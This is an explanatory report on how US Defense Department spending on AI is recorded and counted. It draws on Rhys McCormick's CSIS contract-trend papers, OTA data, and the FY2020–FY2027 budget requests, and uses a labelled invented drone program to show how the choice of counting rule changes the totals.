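# Rhys McCormick's Analyses of Pentagon Spending and What They Show About Military AI

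## How Pentagon money is recorded and what counts as an AI dollar

Rhys McCormick is a defense analyst and a former fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. He worked in its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group, which uses federal contract records to track what the US Department of Defense (DoD, or "the Pentagon") buys. The department has also been called the Department of War since late 2025. CSIS's biographical page, *Rhys McCormick*, lists his subjects as unmanned systems, the global defense industry, and trends in federal and defense contracting.

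Work like Rhys McCormick's is a good starting point for finding out how much the US military spends on artificial intelligence (AI), because it is based on money the government has legally committed rather than on announcements or plans. But the trends papers he published in 2020 and 2021 have no category for AI, mostly because of how the government keeps its books. The same bookkeeping complicates every other attempt to total AI spending.

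The annual series he worked on covers what DoD is buying, how it is buying it, and from whom. McCormick was already codirector of the project for *Defense Acquisition Trends, 2015*, by Ellman, Hunter and colleagues (2016). *Defense Acquisition Trends 2021*, by McCormick and Sanders (2021), describes the method. The team downloads the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's public record of contract actions, in bulk. It joins those records to older DoD ones, so that its database reaches back to 1990, and converts everything to constant dollars to remove the effect of inflation. Then it sorts the contracts by whether they are for products, services or research, by military service, and by "platform portfolio", CSIS's grouping of contracts by type of system. The eleven portfolios include aircraft, space systems, and electronics, communications and sensors. CSIS (2025) has since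 renamed the group that produces the series the Center for the Industrial Base.

Nearly every dollar in these papers is an obligation, and that is only one of several things people mean by "spending".

### From request to payment

It helps to follow one sum of money through the system. The drone program below is invented, and so are all its numbers.

Suppose the administration asks Congress for $120 million to buy drones in fiscal year 2026 (FY2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026). This is the budget request, and none of it can be spent yet. Congress then appropriates $100 million. An appropriation is permission to make commitments, as *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, explains. DoD next signs a contract to pay a drone maker $70 million. This is the obligation, a legal liability that exists from the day the contracting officer signs.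 As the work proceeds, the Treasury makes payments, called outlays, which total $30 million by the end of the year.

The contract also has a ceiling of, say, $250 million, which is the most it could be worth if DoD exercised every option in it, such as a second and third batch of drones. DoD contracting officers enter both obligations and the ceiling in FPDS, in separate fields described in *PGI 204.606 Reporting data*, the department's instructions to them. "Action Obligation" is the total of the funds DoD has obligated. "Base and All Options Value" is the total potential value, including options DoD may never exercise. A third field covers the parts of the contract DoD has actually ordered, whether or not it has fully funded them. In practice, ceilings are well above obligations. CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019* warns that DoD will not exercise every option in its recent agreements,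 and will not necessarily obligate the full value of the ones it does exercise.

An AI award's announced value can far exceed the amount obligated at signing. In June 2025 the Department of Defense announced an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to develop prototype AI for military and office use. The department valued the agreement at $200,000,000 and obligated $1,999,998, or 1 percent, at signing. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) described the money up front and the July 2026 completion date as a stark contrast with the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the headline sum.

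The contrast looks weak in hindsight. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the public record for the agreement, still listed total obligations of $2.0 million at the end of March 2026, and the end date had moved to June 2027. The potential value was $1,999,999, one dollar more than in the original entry. Someone adding up AI ceilings would therefore get $200 million from the announcement and about $2 million from the database for the same agreement.

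The OpenAI award is an Other Transaction Authority (OTA) agreement, which DoD can use in place of a traditional contract. OTA agreements are generally exempt from federal procurement laws and regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. The exemption lets officials write terms that a company new to defense work might accept, but the law limits these agreements to a narrow set of activities, mainly research and prototypes. CSIS's *Defense Acquisition Trends 2020* found that on average 82 percent of OTA obligations over five years went to research and development.

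CSIS reports OTA obligations separately from contract obligations, and by the time of *Defense Acquisition Trends 2023* it was getting the two from different government websites. An analyst who looks only at contracts can therefore miss the kind of agreement DoD used to bring in OpenAI.

### What the public records leave out

The public can see each stage of the money, though not equally well. Requests appear in the budget documents that DoD publishes every year, and appropriations appear in the acts that Congress passes. The main source for obligations is FPDS, which the General Services Administration runs. *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* explains that the agency moved FPDS's public search to SAM.gov, another government site, in February 2026.

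Payments are the hardest to trace. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service found no public database that tracked DoD's contract payments as comprehensively as FPDS tracked its obligations. Tracking has since improved somewhat. *About the Data* (2025), the Treasury's guide to USAspending.gov, says that agencies have had to report payments on individual awards every month since FY2022. But the payment data come from the agencies' accounting systems, while the details of what DoD bought come from FPDS. The site can join the two only when both carry the same award number, so a reader may find a contract with no payments attached, or payments with no contractor. Obligations are therefore the sensible choice for a series that compares twenty years of buying.

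FPDS has holes of its own, and some of them probably matter more for AI than for trucks or fuel.

The largest gap in FPDS comes from secrecy. DoD instructs contracting officers not to report contracts, agreements or orders that are themselves classified. CSIS once estimated that such contracts made up as much as 10 percent of DoD contract spending, according to Inside Government Contracts' *CSIS Report Exposes Dramatic Decreases in DOD Contract Spending in 2013* (2014). That estimate is old and an upper bound, but if it still held in FY2017, when FPDS recorded $320 billion in DoD contract obligations, around $35 billion more could have been missing. The National Security Agency, which intercepts and analyzes foreign communications, does not appear in FPDS at all. Sifting through large amounts of intelligence is an obvious use for AI, so the hidden share of AI work is probably larger than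 the hidden share of other work.

FPDS also omits work that DoD does not buy by contract. It does not record salaries, so when government programmers build a model in a military laboratory, only the equipment and services they buy appear in the data. Grants are excluded too, and the Congressional Research Service notes that DoD supports much of its university research through grants and that more than half of its basic research budget goes to universities. By McCormick and Sanders's count, contracts made up 57.5 percent of defense spending in FY2020.

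Records of subcontracts do exist, but they are unreliable. Suppose the drone maker in the example buys its image-recognition software from a start-up. FPDS lists only the drone maker, which has to report any subcontract of $30,000 or more separately. According to the Treasury's guide, companies have often filed the same subcontracts month after month, so the subcontracts under an award sometimes add up to more than the award. New controls in March 2025 should prevent new duplicates, but they don't correct earlier records. This is a serious problem for counting AI spending, because a specialist software firm may well sell to the Pentagon through a larger company's contract.

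DoD contract data also reach the public after a 90-day delay. A count made on October 1, the day after a fiscal year closes, would leave out everything DoD signed from early July onward.

Some entries are also wrong. The Congressional Research Service reports that in early 2016 its analysts noticed FPDS had about $3 billion a year in DoD contracts under a type of public-private competition that Congress had forbidden agencies to start. DoD's procurement office attributed most of it to coding errors, and the figure later fell to about $150 million a year. Officials at the General Services Administration say that mistakes in FPDS do not substantively change the larger picture. They are likely right about the total, since $3 billion was roughly 1 percent of DoD's contract obligations, but an error of that size could be larger than all the spending in a small category.

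### Why AI has no line of its own

Even a complete and accurate FPDS would not contain an AI total, because officials give each contract a single product or service code, chosen for whatever makes up the largest part of the purchase. In the official manual's example, a contract for $1,000 of lumber and $500 of pipe is coded as lumber, so the pipe does not appear in any count by code.

AI very often accounts for only a small part of a contract's value. Most of the value of a contract for drones with image-recognition software is in the drones, so the contracting officer will code it as a drone contract. The codes also describe the type of product DoD is buying, such as guided missiles, fire control equipment or ground vehicles, rather than the technique inside it. Two targeting systems may carry the same code even though one relies on a trained neural network and the other on rules an engineer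 wrote by hand. A third system, bought as a research project or a monthly service, may do the same job as the first but have a different code. CSIS's platform portfolios don't identify AI spending either, because they also group contracts by the kind of system rather than the software inside it.

When CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, looked for AI in federal contracts, it found that key technologies often span multiple industry codes, so someone with expert knowledge has to judge which contracts are relevant.

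That leaves the description, a short text the contracting officer types in. DoD instructs officers to write it in plain English that the public can understand, but according to the Treasury's guide, some descriptions consist of administrative codes or contain no meaningful information. The OpenAI agreement is easy to identify because its description contains the words "frontier AI". Its industry code is blank, and its place of performance is listed as Las Vegas, although the description puts most of the work in the Washington area. A search for AI terms would miss a drone contract described as "unmanned aircraft, spare parts and training".

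### Three ways to count

The records do not define an AI dollar, so anyone counting AI spending has to choose a definition. There are broadly three rules, and the AI total for the invented drone program depends heavily on which one they use. Congress has appropriated $100 million for the program, including $8 million for image-recognition software. Neither the budget line nor the contract mentions AI.

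The narrowest rule is to count only money labeled as AI, which puts the drones at $0. A wider rule is to count all the money in any program that contains AI, which puts them at $100 million. A third option is to estimate the AI share, which gives $8 million.

The rule is only half of the choice, since the same program also has a request, an obligation, a payment and a ceiling. If the software makes up 8 percent at every stage, the possible answers look like this:

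| Figure taken from the invented program | Labelled AI only | Whole program | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request, $120 million | $0 | $120 million | $9.6 million |
| Appropriation, $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $8 million |
| Obligation, $70 million | $0 | $70 million | $5.6 million |
| Payment, $30 million | $0 | $30 million | $2.4 million |
| Contract ceiling, $250 million | $0 | $250 million | $20 million |

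All of these numbers are correct. For the same contract, a newspaper could report a $250 million AI drone deal and a skeptic could reply that the government has paid $2.4 million for AI.

The share is probably the right answer to how much DoD pays for AI itself, but it is hard to obtain because the split between software and airframe may exist only in the drone maker's own accounts. The $8 million might cover only the software license, or it might also cover the engineers who fit the software to the camera, the processor it runs on, and the people who label the training images. Including any of these extra items is defensible, and together they could easily double the figure.

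Counting whole programs may be useful for judging how far the military relies on AI. If the drone cannot find its target without the software, then all $100 million buys a weapon that depends on AI. But the count is a poor measure of what AI costs, and it gets worse as the technology spreads, because once most new aircraft have some machine learning in them, most of the aircraft budget will count as AI spending.

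Anyone can check labels, but they depend on what officials choose to write. A program office can add "AI-enabled" to a description without changing what it buys, and it has some reason to do so when its superiors are asking for AI.

In practice people mix the rules. A keyword count selects budget lines or contracts by label, searching for phrases such as "artificial intelligence," but usually adds up the full amount of each match. CSET thought its own keyword total "likely underrepresents" federal purchases of AI because it leaves out services in which AI is one unmentioned part. A keyword count can also overstate spending. If the description of the drone contract included the words "with AI-based image recognition," the count would include the full $70 million obligation instead of none of it, although the software would still account for $5.6 million.

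## What McCormick's contract data show

McCormick's trend papers for 2019 to 2021 measure how far DoD's contracts moved toward research and new technology after the Pentagon set new priorities in 2018, and how much research money went through OTA agreements instead of contracts. Both measures include AI spending, but neither the trend papers nor the two studies of OTA agreements he worked on in 2021 give a total for it.

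### How CSIS sorts a contract

CSIS starts with the product or service code on each contract. It publishes lookup tables that translate the government's codes into its own categories, and one code can place a contract in several of them. For example, CSIS counts an agreement coded "R&D- Defense Other: Services (Advanced Development)" as research rather than as a product or a service. It also assigns the agreement to the advanced technology development stage of research and to a platform portfolio called Other R&D and Knowledge Based. CSIS identifies the military service from the office that signed the agreement.

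DoD numbers its research stages by how mature a project is, so an AI project could be in any of them. Basic research is 6.1 and applied research is 6.2. The middle stages are advanced technology development (6.3) and component development and prototypes (6.4). In system development and demonstration (6.5), a company engineers a complete weapon for production, and 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in service.

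AI research that isn't tied to a particular weapon would probably be counted in the Other R&D and Knowledge Based portfolio. *Trends in Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority Usage* (McCormick, 2021) describes that portfolio as a catch-all that includes biomedical work and technical services. Of the five codes with the most OTA money in the portfolio, two are medical and one is for combat training. Growth in the portfolio is therefore weak evidence of growth in AI, and in FY2020 most of that growth came from the COVID-19 response.

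### Did contracts follow the 2018 strategy?

McCormick's 2020 paper for CSIS repeats the previous year's finding that contract data had not yet shown a significant shift toward the emerging technologies emphasized in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's statement of its priorities. The comparison behind this finding is too coarse to show whether the Pentagon was slow to buy AI.

In the 2019 paper for CSIS, McCormick examined whether money had moved from buying equipment to developing it. In FY2018, product contracts grew 11 percent, service contracts 10 percent and research contracts 4 percent, which left research with its smallest share of contract obligations this century. Product contracts had already grown faster than research contracts between FY2015 and FY2017, by 22 percent compared with 6 percent, according to CSIS's *Acquisition Trends 2018*. McCormick's research total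 covers everything from rocket engines to medicine.

He also looked at the parts of the industry that the strategy favored, which his papers list as nuclear weapons, space, cyberspace, air and missile defense, and C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). AI is not on the list, although the strategy's public summary named it among the technologies DoD should invest in. C4ISR comes closest, since sorting surveillance images is a typical use of military AI. CSIS tracks C4ISR mainly through the portfolio for electronics, communications and sensors, where AI software would be grouped with radios and radars.

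By FY2020 the favored areas had still not pulled ahead. These are the contract obligations that McCormick and Sanders give in their 2021 trends paper, in constant FY2020 dollars:

| Portfolio | FY2019 | FY2020 | Change in one year | Change since FY2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, communications and sensors | $55.8 billion | $54.9 billion | −2% | +28% |
| Space systems | $7.3 billion | $7.2 billion | −1% | +12% |
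| Air and missile defense | $11.5 billion | $14.8 billion | +29% | +45% |
| Aircraft | $92.0 billion | $105.1 billion | +14% | +56% |
| Ships and submarines | $34.0 billion | $40.0 billion | +18% | +70% |
| All contracts | $391.5 billion | $421.3 billion | +8% | +41% |

The first three rows are priorities of the strategy, and aircraft and ships are not. Only air and missile defense grew faster than the overall rate, after falling 18 percent the year before. McCormick and Sanders conclude that few if any of the priority areas stood out from the rest.

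That is fairly good evidence that large sums did not move quickly toward space or electronics. It is very limited evidence about AI, because the portfolios are so big. If AI had made up $500 million of the electronics portfolio in FY2019 and doubled the next year, the increase would have raised the portfolio by less than 1 percent, and the table would still have shown a decline.

### The move to OTA agreements

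Some of the research money that seemed to be missing from contracts was in other transaction authority (OTA) agreements. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DoD's agency for high-risk research, has been able to use these agreements since 1989, but they stayed rare until Congress changed the rules in the defense authorization acts for FY2015 and FY2016. McCormick and Sanders (2021), in *Trends in Department of Defense Other Transaction Authority (OTA) Usage*, explain that the changes widened the range of prototypes DoD could pay for this way, made the authority permanent, and let DoD follow a prototype with a production contract. Congress wanted to attract companies that avoid government work because of its overhead and one-size-fits-all rules, and Pentagon leaders wanted to buy faster.

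OTA agreements rose from 3 percent of DoD's research and development portfolio in FY2015 to 18 percent in FY2019, according to ExecutiveGov's *CSIS Report*, a news summary of another McCormick paper.

By FY2020, analysts could no longer track Pentagon research spending through contracts alone. Research contracts fell slightly that year, from $30.3 billion to $30.2 billion, while research under OTA agreements rose from $6.7 billion to $14.8 billion. Together, they rose 22 percent, from $37.0 billion to $45.0 billion.

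This matters for AI because the rule changes were meant to attract companies like software start-ups. But these companies are hard to find in the OTA records. Between FY2015 and FY2020, ten consortia received 66 percent of all OTA obligations. A consortium is a group of companies and universities whose manager signs the agreement with DoD and passes the work on to members. The manager's name goes in the public record, so a list of top OTA recipients can omit the firm that wrote the software.

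A few technology companies appear under their own names. The August 2021 report by McCormick and Sanders lists $660 million for Microsoft over the six years, and $120 million from the Army for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Neither figure is an AI total, since the tables do not describe what DoD bought.

### One agreement behind most of the surge

Most of the 22 percent increase in research was for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. In their August report, McCormick and Sanders traced $7.1 billion of the FY2020 increase to a single OTA agreement with a consortium for medical defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The four largest transactions that year totaled nearly $6.8 billion, and each one's description mentions the COVID-19 response.

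Taking that $7.1 billion out changes the picture:

| | FY2019 | FY2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research contracts | $30.3 billion | $30.2 billion | −0.5% |
| OTA research | $6.7 billion | $14.8 billion | +122% |
| Both together | $37.0 billion | $45.0 billion | +22% |
| Both, without the $7.1 billion | $37.0 billion | $37.9 billion | +2% |

All contracts grew 8 percent in the same year, so research other than the pandemic response became a smaller share of the total. By the test McCormick had used in 2019, DoD was still not shifting its money from equipment to research. OTA agreements as a whole kept growing, by a reported 113 percent, or about 20 percent without the COVID-19 money.

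Some of the $7.1 billion paid for mass production of vaccines and treatments, not research. CSIS counted all of it as research in its tables because the agreement carried a single code, the one for advanced development. A large agreement to develop an AI model and then run it for a million users could be misclassified in the same way.

Neither of the May 2021 papers mentions the pandemic, and this omission led McCormick and Sanders to what looks like a mistake in the trends paper. They noted that late-stage development contracts were falling while OTA research had passed $14 billion, and they wrote that a "sizable percentage" of the OTA money went to late-stage weapons. The breakdown McCormick published the same day does not support this. It lists $0.5 billion in OTA obligations for system development and demonstration, down 37 percent from the year before, and less than 1 percent of OTA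 obligations for operational systems development. Together they account for about 4 percent of OTA spending.

Obligations under OTA agreements rose 113 percent in FY2020, but the agreements' ceilings, or potential value, rose only 1 percent, a hint that the year was unusual. McCormick took this as a sign that growth would slow. He had reason to, since ceilings had jumped 138 percent in FY2018, from $11.1 billion to $26.8 billion, and obligations rose 75 percent the following year. But ceilings are only a loose guide to future obligations, because unused potential value carries over until an agreement ends. The COVID-19 agreement's identification number suggests that DoD signed it in FY2016. If so, officials could put billions of dollars into it in 2020 without starting a new agreement.

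### Totals that disagree

McCormick's papers give three different OTA totals for FY2019: $7.7 billion in the 2020 paper, $6.6 billion in the 2021 trends paper, and $7.6 billion in the companion OTA study, which directly follows the trends paper in the same conference proceedings.

Inflation does not explain the differences, because the 2020 paper uses FY2019 dollars and the other two use FY2020 dollars, which should make the later figures slightly higher, at around $7.9 billion. The small gap between that and $7.6 billion may come from a change in data source, since the OTA studies use records downloaded directly from the government's contract sites instead of the bulk files on USAspending.gov.

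The $6.6 billion looks like an error. For FY2020, the same trends paper gives total OTA obligations of $14.1 billion but research obligations of $14.8 billion, even though research is only part of the total. The companion study gives the same research figure and a total of $16.2 billion, which is large enough to include it. Both of the trends paper's totals are about 13 percent lower than the companion study's, but the growth rates are identical. Missing agreements would be unlikely to produce such an even gap. A wrong inflation adjustment would, though that explanation is only a guess.

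The August report is the best source for OTA totals, but it also has errors. It reports that the Army's OTA spending on products grew 1,723 percent in FY2020, from $0.45 billion to $0.65 billion, but that is a 44 percent increase. Its six-year DoD total is $32.5 billion in the table of contracting offices and $34.1 billion in the table of vendors.

None of this casts doubt on the basic trend, because OTA spending grew many times over in every version, but the huge percentages are less reliable. Breaking Defense (2020) reported growth of 712 percent since FY2015, and the 2021 papers, with one more year of data, reported 2,030 percent. Part of the jump comes from the FY2015 figure, which is $0.95 billion in the 2020 paper and $0.76 billion in the later ones. With the older figure, growth to FY2020 would be about 1,600 percent.

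### How long contracts take to follow priorities

McCormick did not expect the 2018 strategy to show up in contract data immediately. His 2019 symposium paper for CSIS says that the data often take two years to reflect a reform or a change in priorities, and cites a study he and four colleagues published in 2015 on acquisition reforms. The 2021 trends paper says only that the response can take years.

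Timing explains much of the delay. The strategy came out in January 2018, a quarter of the way into FY2018 and long after the administration had sent Congress its budget request for that year. The 2020 paper calls FY2019 the first full year planned and carried out under the strategy, while the 2021 paper describes FY2020 as one of the first years with a budget developed in accordance with it. A finding of no significant shift in FY2018 was therefore almost inevitable. The weak results for FY2020 are more informative because the two years had passed by then.

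If the two-year rule applies to AI, a priority DoD set in 2026 should be visible in contracts from FY2028. The public would not see data for all of FY2028 until around the start of 2029, because of the 90-day delay in releasing them. But the rule comes from reforms of the buying process and describes totals. Single purchases can move much faster, particularly under OTA agreements.

A recent case is consistent with a slow response. In a March 2025 memorandum on modern software acquisition, the Secretary of Defense complained that DoD still bought software through a process designed for hardware. That December, *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), from GovWin IQ, a market-research service for government contractors, found that spending through non-traditional methods had not really increased. Nine months is too short to call the policy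 a failure.

A signed agreement also doesn't mean the military has adopted a technology. Only about 2 percent of DoD's OTA obligations in FY2020 were for production agreements, and nearly all the rest officially paid for prototypes. McCormick's 2020 paper for CSIS discusses whether those prototypes could go straight into production or would need more engineering first, because prototype builders usually focus less on keeping a product working in the field. It also raises doubts about whether all companies new to defense could manage large-scale production. Software is cheaper to copy than a missile, so large-scale production is probably less of a problem for AI. But AI prototypes may still need more engineering, since a model that does well in a trial also has to work with military networks and be kept up to date.

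McCormick's trend data end in September 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how DoD responded to the current generation of AI. His CSIS colleagues have continued the series, and their later work includes a measure of spending on remotely crewed vehicles (drones). That measure is closer to AI than any of the platform portfolios, but it is a poor substitute for a count of AI spending. It can include drones that human pilots fly by radio with no AI on board, and it misses AI software that involves no vehicle, such as a program that sorts intelligence reports.

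## AI in the Pentagon's budget requests

AI is easier to find in budget requests than in contract records, because requests describe programs in paragraphs instead of codes. With each request, DoD sends Congress "justification books" that explain what every research program is for and what it should cost. Requests also come out earlier. DoD published its FY2027 plans in April 2026, about twenty months before the public could see a full year of the contracts they would fund. But a request is only a proposal, and by December Congress had not supported most of the AI money proposed for FY2027.

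An analyst who wants an AI total from these documents can take DoD's own figure, search the program descriptions for AI terms, or read the descriptions one by one and judge how much of each program is AI. Reading is the most accurate method, but it takes so long that analysts usually do it only for a few large programs.

### The official total

DoD put its AI request at $927 million for FY2020, $874 million for FY2022, and $1.8 billion for both FY2024 and FY2025. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $2.5 billion for FY2021 does not fit with these, since it would mean that the request nearly tripled in one year and then fell by almost two-thirds the next.

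The $2.5 billion probably includes autonomy. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, give the FY2021 request as $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI, which add up to $2.5 billion. The FY2021 request for AI alone was slightly lower than the requests for FY2020 and FY2022.

The doubling between FY2022 and FY2024 is harder to interpret. DoD may have planned to buy twice as much AI, or it may have started counting more of its programs as AI. Determining which would require a list of the programs included in each total. The Georgetown study had already recommended that DoD be clearer about its funding for AI and autonomy and how much the two overlap.

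### Searching the descriptions

For their own estimate, Konaev and colleagues searched the FY2020 research books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They looked only at the three earliest stages of research. The books divide the money into program elements, which contain projects, which contain smaller pieces of work that the researchers call components. They classified 13 of the 143 program elements and 287 of the 2,312 components as related to AI.

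The total depends on which level one adds up. Counting components stays closest to the AI work, but misses projects whose costs the books don't break down that far. Counting program elements brings in a lot of unrelated research, and misses AI work inside programs whose overall description doesn't mention it. The study's maximum estimate takes every matching program element in full, then adds matching projects and components from elsewhere. These are its AI totals for FY2018 to FY2020 combined:

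| Research stage | Components | Program elements | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Applied | $2.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Advanced | $1.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.6 billion |

The first two totals agree only by coincidence. Counting program elements gives almost twice as much basic research as counting components, but less than a sixth as much advanced research.

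The Air Force's University Research Initiatives program shows how this happens. Its description lists AI among many research topics, including nanotechnology and sensor networks, so a count by program element includes the program's full $1.15 billion for FY2018 to FY2024. None of its six components contains an AI term, so a count by component includes none of that money. The actual amount for AI is presumably somewhere in between, but probably much closer to zero.

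The results also depend on the choice of keywords. The AI list includes "image processing" and "pattern matching", which engineers were doing long before modern machine learning. The autonomy list includes "algorithm" and "predictive", so a conventional forecasting project could match. According to the study, program managers may also have mentioned AI in descriptions of work that involves little of it.

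The estimates average $2.0 billion to $3.9 billion a year over three years, compared with the official $927 million for FY2020. The search left out later stages of development and every defense-wide office except DARPA, so a complete search would have found more. DoD's figure probably missed some AI spending, while the search probably included some spending that wasn't for AI. Konaev and colleagues suggest treating their numbers more as a sign of the military's priorities than as a financial estimate, which seems right.

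Closer reading lowered the figures. Three large programs held about 80 percent of the money that the search had counted as basic AI research. One of them, DARPA's Defense Research Sciences, had a budget of $2.9 billion for FY2018 to FY2024, but only 19 of its 50 components related to AI. Those components cost $483 million over the first three years. That figure includes the full cost of each component, though some surely included other work.

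### Twelve times the official figure

The gap between the official figure and a keyword count was much wider in FY2025. DoD's figure was $1.8 billion, while the market-research firm Deltek counted $20.9 billion, almost twelve times as much. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) explains that the firm's analysts search the request for AI and machine learning terms and include the whole budget of any program that uses the technology "in part or in total". The budget data are not detailed enough to separate the AI share.

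If the official $1.8 billion covered all the AI in those programs, AI would make up about 9 percent of their budgets. That share is plausible for missile-defense, robotics and intelligence programs, but nobody outside DoD can check it because the two totals may not cover the same programs.

The counting rule also affects whether military AI spending appears to have grown or shrunk. The official figure doubled between FY2022 and FY2024 and then stayed flat. Deltek's total was also flat in FY2025, rising by only $25 million, but it was $2.4 billion, or about 10 percent, lower than in FY2023.

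Deltek did not think AI was necessarily shrinking. The number of matching programs had gone up, and many of the ten largest had grown. The decline came from one or two big cuts in each part of the department, to programs such as Army Missile Defense Systems Integration and the Air Force's Aerospace Vehicles Technologies. Judging by their titles, many of these programs contain a lot besides AI.

Such a count can move in the opposite direction from actual AI spending. In the invented drone program, $8 million of the $100 million budget goes to image-recognition software. If DoD cut the program to $80 million the next year but doubled the software spending to $16 million, Deltek's method would show AI spending falling by 20 percent.

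The decline may also be overstated because the FY2023 figure is the amount Congress enacted, while the FY2025 figure is a request. Congress often adds money for research, and it may have done so for these programs in FY2023.

### From AI to "AI and autonomy"

In FY2026 the Pentagon's headline figure of $13.4 billion covered AI and autonomy together. Of that, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, and reportedly only about $200 million was for AI technology itself. Because the category had changed, comparing either the total or the $200 million with the previous year's $1.8 billion is not very meaningful. The first comparison would suggest a sevenfold increase, and the second a cut of almost 90 percent.

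In the 2020 Georgetown study, more than two-thirds of the AI research money was also for autonomy, but less than a third of the autonomy money was also for AI. Adding autonomy to an AI total therefore brings in mostly non-AI work. By the study's component count, research on AI, autonomy or both came to about $17 billion over three years, roughly three times the amount for AI.

The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) does not confirm the $200 million figure. It covers $113.3 billion that the department received through reconciliation, which lets Congress pass budget measures by simple majority. The overview sorts that money by section of the law and has no category for AI and autonomy. Three line items mention AI: $500 million for Cyber Command's AI work, $250 million for an AI "ecosystem", and $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems.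 They total $895 million, more than four times the reported figure.

Both numbers could be right. AI for cyber operations may not belong in a category built around drones, and the $145 million may be counted there as part of the drones. But $200 million is clearly too low as a total for AI in the FY2026 request. So is $895 million, since it leaves out the regular budget and any AI inside programs with other names. For example, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an autonomous drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, has its own $678 million line under "air superiority".

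### The FY2027 request

For FY2027 DoD asked for $1.45 trillion, usually rounded to $1.5 trillion. About $1.1 trillion was discretionary money, the kind Congress provides in its annual spending bills, and $350 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill. Nearly all the big AI and drone money was in the second part. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

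| Line | Request |
|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion |

The drone money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over from Replicator, an earlier effort to field large numbers of drones. DAWG's full request was about $54.6 billion. The extra $1 billion was presumably in the regular budget, so about 98 percent of the request relied on reconciliation.

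Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at a hearing in May that the group had received $225 million in FY2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The request is therefore more than 240 times the previous year's budget, but this comparison exaggerates the growth, since DoD calls Drone Dominance a "multi-year investment".

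Most of the drone money would go to things other than AI. The largest amounts are $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion to defend against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers. Another $4.3 billion would train and support operators. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy", the software and control systems that let drones work together. Defense officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that all the money in the wider $70 billion plan for drones and counter-drone weapons would go into existing systems and technologies.

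The computing money has a stronger claim to be AI spending, but even here there are several totals in circulation:

| FY2027 figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $58.5 billion | AI plus joint command and control |
| $48.9 billion | The three reconciliation lines with AI in their names |
| $46.0 billion | Sovereign AI Infrastructure |
| $29.5 billion | The "AI Arsenal" of data centers and supercomputers |
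| $4.2 billion | The procurement line for Sovereign AI Infrastructure |

The largest figure, from the government technology news site MeriTalk, includes the $46.0 billion, so adding the two would count that money twice. The $29.5 billion reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* is probably also part of the $46.0 billion. DoD justifies both in much the same way, as a replacement for scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

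The smallest figure is the most misleading on its own, because it is less than a tenth of what DoD's reconciliation document requests under the same name. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes it as the program's entire documented budget history. That is true of the procurement book, where the line had no money in FY2025 or FY2026.

Infrastructure makes up 94 percent of the $48.9 billion FY2027 total, so the total depends almost entirely on whether the department's data centers count as AI spending. Whether to count the processor that runs a drone's software makes much less difference. Counting the data centers is reasonable, since large models can't run without them, but the resulting total is mostly a construction and hardware budget and a poor measure of how many AI systems the military would use. The Pace Setting Projects, which would apply AI to jobs such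 as intelligence reporting and maintenance, came to $500 million.

### What Congress did with it

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year defense budget for FY2027, and the reconciliation bill looked dead.

The committees left out the reconciliation money from the start. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) announced a bill in June with $1 billion for DAWG. In August, McDougal (2026) found in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* that three of the four defense committees had released bills close to the $1.1 trillion regular request, and that none had included any of the $350 billion sought through reconciliation. Republicans were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used in the war with Iran.

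By late October, defense officials were reportedly planning for about $1.1 trillion (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*). The Democrats then won the midterm elections. In late November, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that the final budget would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

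According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's version, released in November, keeps nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request by moving it into the regular budget, and gives DAWG an additional $3 billion spread across the military services. Even if that comes on top of the original $1 billion, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what DoD requested.

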